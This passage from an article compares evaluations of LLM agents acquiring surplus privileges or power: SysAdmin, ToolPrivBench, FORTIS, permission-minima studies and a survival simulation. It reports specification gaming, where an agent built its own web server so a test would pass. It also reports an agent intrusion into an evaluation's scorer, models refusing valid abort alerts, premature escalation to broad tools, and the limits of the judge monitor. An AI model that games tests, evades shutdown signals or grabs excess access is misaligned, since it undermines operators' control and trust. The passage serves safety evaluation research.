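The correction subtracts about half a percentage point from the rate of every model that had any flags. This assumes false flags were equally common for all of them, which they may not have been. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 24 of the 51 flags, and if all 11 rejected flags had been among those 24, its rate would be 3.25 percent. It was also the judge, so any failure to recognize its own typical behavior would affect its result.

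Flags were more common in longer runs. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. The difference remained when Azarm and colleagues compared runs of the same task, where each extra turn raised the odds of a flag by about 22 percent. They treat the number of turns as a sign of difficulty, but a longer run also contains more commands that could be flagged, and a model that does unrequested work makes its own run longer. When the models were analyzed separately, the pattern was clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not for four of the others.

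### From a gap to a flag

Azarm and colleagues set out to measure the gap between the resources a model acquired and the resources it needed, but their results give only the share of tasks, 1.82 percent, in which the judge thought a model went too far. A model that installed one unnecessary program and a model that took over the whole machine would each count as one such task.

The minimum also depended on the judge. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that the judge, like the models, could be unsure what a task required. It tended to flag too much at first, so they revised its instructions. They also tuned it not to flag unneeded increases in privileges where these were standard practice, such as using *sudo* (a command for acting as administrator). That is reasonable in a test for unusual behaviour, but it excludes much of what we would call surplus access. Azarm and colleagues suggest that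 future work could count these cases to give an upper bound.

We also don't know how many cases the judge missed, and the corrected rates assume that it missed none. The reviewers first checked 51 randomly chosen tasks without flags and agreed with the judge on all of them, but that result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 5.7 percent of the unflagged tasks, or about 157, being power-seeking. They then checked more and found no errors, which lowers the upper bound, but they didn't check all 2,749. The judge also flagged all 40 runs in which the instructions explicitly told a model to expand its privileges and persist despite termination signals. This shows that it can detect open power-seeking, which is easier to spot than a single unneeded permission. Tu and Tu report that an Anthropic classifier missed 17 percent of 52 known overeager actions by coding agents. They use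 fixed checks instead of a judge in their own training.

Some of the flagged behaviour looks more like confusion than power-seeking. After finishing its assigned task, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started another in the queue, guessing what it involved from its name. In one run it installed two programs and wrote a script for a data-processing task that it had invented. The judge was right that the assigned task didn't need the programs, which makes them surplus whatever the model's motive. But the model seems to have treated the list of future tasks as permission to start them, so this behaviour is poor evidence of power-seeking.

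Some behaviour went beyond the task but didn't count towards the power-seeking rate. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to restore a connection to example.com. The test checked for an older version of the page, so the model set up its own web server with that version and redirected the address to it. The judge had to put each behaviour in a single category and chose specification gaming, which means passing a test without doing what the test is meant to check, so these changes to the machine scored 0 for power-seeking.

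In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that an intrusion by OpenAI agents in July seemed mainly aimed at understanding an evaluation's scorer. An agent can therefore seek unauthorised access for the sake of its assigned test. If a supervisor defined success as a passing score, and an agent could pass only by getting into the scorer, that access would count as necessary under the surplus formula. Like the key in the staff-only drawer, it would still be unauthorised.

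Azarm and colleagues' definition also includes evading oversight, but they scored one form of this separately. During some runs, they sent an alert with a valid security code that told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, usually because it thought someone was impersonating its operators, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. The 1.82 percent rate doesn't include these refusals. A measure of surplus access can reasonably leave them out, because refusing gives the model no new permissions, but the rate therefore doesn't cover everything in the definition.

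The runs were also short. Azarm and colleagues note that ten tasks of at most 25 turns may not give a model enough time to benefit from accumulating control, and they recommend tests that last days or weeks. Every run used the same tasks in the same order. Low rates in these short runs are some reassurance about routine system administration with these models, but they are weak evidence about an agent that runs for a month.

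### Minimums built into the test

Other researchers design the tools so that they know in advance what access a task needs and don't have to ask a judge. In ToolPrivBench, from Yang and colleagues' *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, each of 544 scenarios offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six can do the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. The narrow tools use the ordinary personnel system, while the broad ones include tools that write directly to the database or change every company directory with master credentials.

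The first call to each narrow tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. Yang and colleagues count the agent as over-privileged if it uses a broad tool while it still has a narrow one to try. Six of the eleven models they tested did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios. It went straight to a broad tool in only 5 of them, tried one narrow tool first in 13, and tried two first in 35.

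Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the scenarios on eight models and found a gap in this score. Every narrow tool works on the second call, so an agent never needs a broad one. But once it has tried all three narrow tools, the score no longer counts a broad tool as excess. The difference is large for some models:

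| Model, with no special instruction | Uses a broad tool before trying every narrow one | Uses a broad tool at any point | Completes the task with narrow tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

The last column shows why a test of surplus access also has to report success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broad tool, but it completed about a fifth of the tasks by any means. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Grok 4 Fast had no flags in SysAdmin, but it completed at most 43 percent of its tasks because it gave up early on hard ones.

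Parkinson and colleagues also ran three small models without the errors. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1 percent of scenarios without errors and moved to one prematurely in 56.6 percent with them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1 and 63.4 percent. Most of the excess in these two models was a response to failure, which fits an agent trying to finish its task better than one seeking broad access for its own sake. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 12.9 percent either way. Yang and colleagues had reported 55.9 percent for that model, so a single score can depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

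Labeling each tool with its privilege level reduced premature use of broad tools in most cases, but often only delayed that use. On one task, Qwen3.5-397B had switched to a broad tool after one error. With the labels, it tried all three narrow tools once before using the same broad tool, which no longer counted as premature. When Parkinson and colleagues added an instruction to prefer minimum permissions and retry at the same level, the model called the first narrow tool again and succeeded. Across all scenarios, the labels and instruction together raised the share that Qwen3.5-397B completed using only narrow tools from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

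*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the minimum access a request needs by giving every skill and tool a privilege level from 0, for observation only, to 4, for bulk or administrative control. The right skill is the one with the lowest level that can complete the request, and the sets of skills are designed so that only one qualifies. The ten models tested see descriptions but not levels, and are not told to use the least privilege. In 600 requests involving email, online shopping and files, they failed 35.5 to 52.7 percent of the time, mostly by choosing too broad a skill.

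In a second part, models chose the tools for a skill they had already received. Here Li and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the minimum set, so an unnecessary tool for reading one message counts the same as an unnecessary tool for deleting a whole mailbox.

| Test | What sets the minimum | What counts as excess | Results across models |
|---|---|---|---|
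| SysAdmin | A judge's view of what each task required | An action beyond the task, unless it is standard practice | 0 to 5.56% of tasks, corrected |
| ToolPrivBench | Narrow tools designed to be sufficient | Using a broad tool while a narrow one is untried | 2.6 to 64.9% of scenarios |
| FORTIS, choice of skill | The lowest sufficient level on a ladder | Choosing a skill at a higher level | 35.5 to 52.7% of requests, including failures to choose |

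These rates measure different things and can differ widely for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in ToolPrivBench, at 2.6 percent, but failed 40.3 percent of the skill choices in FORTIS. This is probably partly because ToolPrivBench discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was ambiguous, while FORTIS deliberately included requests whose wording suggested a broader scope than necessary. The broad options in FORTIS also tend to require fewer details from the model, which makes them convenient. Real requests are often vague, so this is a useful test of restraint. But if a user's wording suggests a broader job, the minimum access the task needs is less certain than a single correct answer implies.

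### Tasks with more than one minimum

Outside a designed test, a task may have more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and worked out every such set for each task. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services, 29.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks had at least two, neither containing the other. For Google's services, the figure was 3.2 percent. The example of two key rings, one opening rooms A and B and the other A and C, therefore has real counterparts. Because Xu's tasks come from the structure of the tables, agents may meet such cases more or less often than these figures suggest.

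One of Xu's examples is reading information about projects in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two permissions is enough:

| Permission | Operations it allows | Operations that change something | Services it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery access | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only access to Google Cloud | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Under the surplus formula, which agent took too much access depends on which operations we count. If we count all operations, BigQuery access is the minimum, and an agent with read-only access has a surplus of 279. If we count only operations that change something, read-only access is the minimum, and an agent with BigQuery access has a surplus of 83.

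Ranking permissions by level can hide the difference between a broad permission and a narrow one. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and it gives level 4 to two permissions that are each sufficient for the same task, although one allows 355 operations and the other 11. A test that compared only levels would treat them as equal. Xu also notes that Li and colleagues' annotators agreed on 193 of the 200 labels they checked, and that the seven disagreements were mainly about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones was the minimum access the task needed.

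Xu then asked six models to choose from lists that mixed the smallest sufficient sets of permissions with larger ones. In 1,708 decisions, the models picked one of the smallest sets 99.0 percent of the time. This is far better than the results in FORTIS, but Xu told the models to choose the least additional authority, and every option was sufficient. Xu also compared the options on four measures: total operations, operations that change something, services reached, and whether the permissions include administrative functions. In 22.1 percent of decisions, another option on the list was at least as small as the model's choice on all four measures and smaller on at least one. A test that checks only whether the agent chose one of the smallest sets would give nearly all of these decisions a perfect score. Xu recommends reporting which of the smallest sets the agent chose and showing the alternatives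 to whoever approves the permissions.

The minimum access a task needs can also depend on how an agent does it. AuthBench asks models to write a set of permissions before work begins, and Xu reports that its designers recognise that agents may solve the same task by different routes and so need different access. According to Tu and Tu, leading models tested on this benchmark both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't.

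### More than survival requires

Another possible minimum is what an agent needs to survive, with anything it gathers beyond that counted as surplus. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community of 25 language model agents that work in factories, exchange messages, and can give each other resources or attack each other. Each agent has to consume about one unit of resources a day and is removed from the community if it can't.

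How much of an agent's holdings counts as surplus depends on how long the agent has to survive. Each agent starts with between seven and nine units. An agent with eight has a surplus of seven if it only has to survive today, and no surplus if it has to survive eight days without income. The 25 agents need about 25 units a day, and the factories together can never quite produce that many, so at first the community can't live on its daily output. An agent that saves resources may only be doing what it must to survive. Zhang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5-thinking, to detect behaviour such as power-seeking, which again leaves part of the decision to a judge.

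A survival standard can also conflict with a task standard. If an owner sends an agent to buy 100 units, the agent needs all of them for its task, but nearly all are surplus to its survival. Conversely, an agent whose only task ends today may need a supply for tomorrow to survive, but its task doesn't require it to survive until then. A survival test would count the access this agent gains to keep itself running as necessary, while SysAdmin would count the same access as self-preservation.
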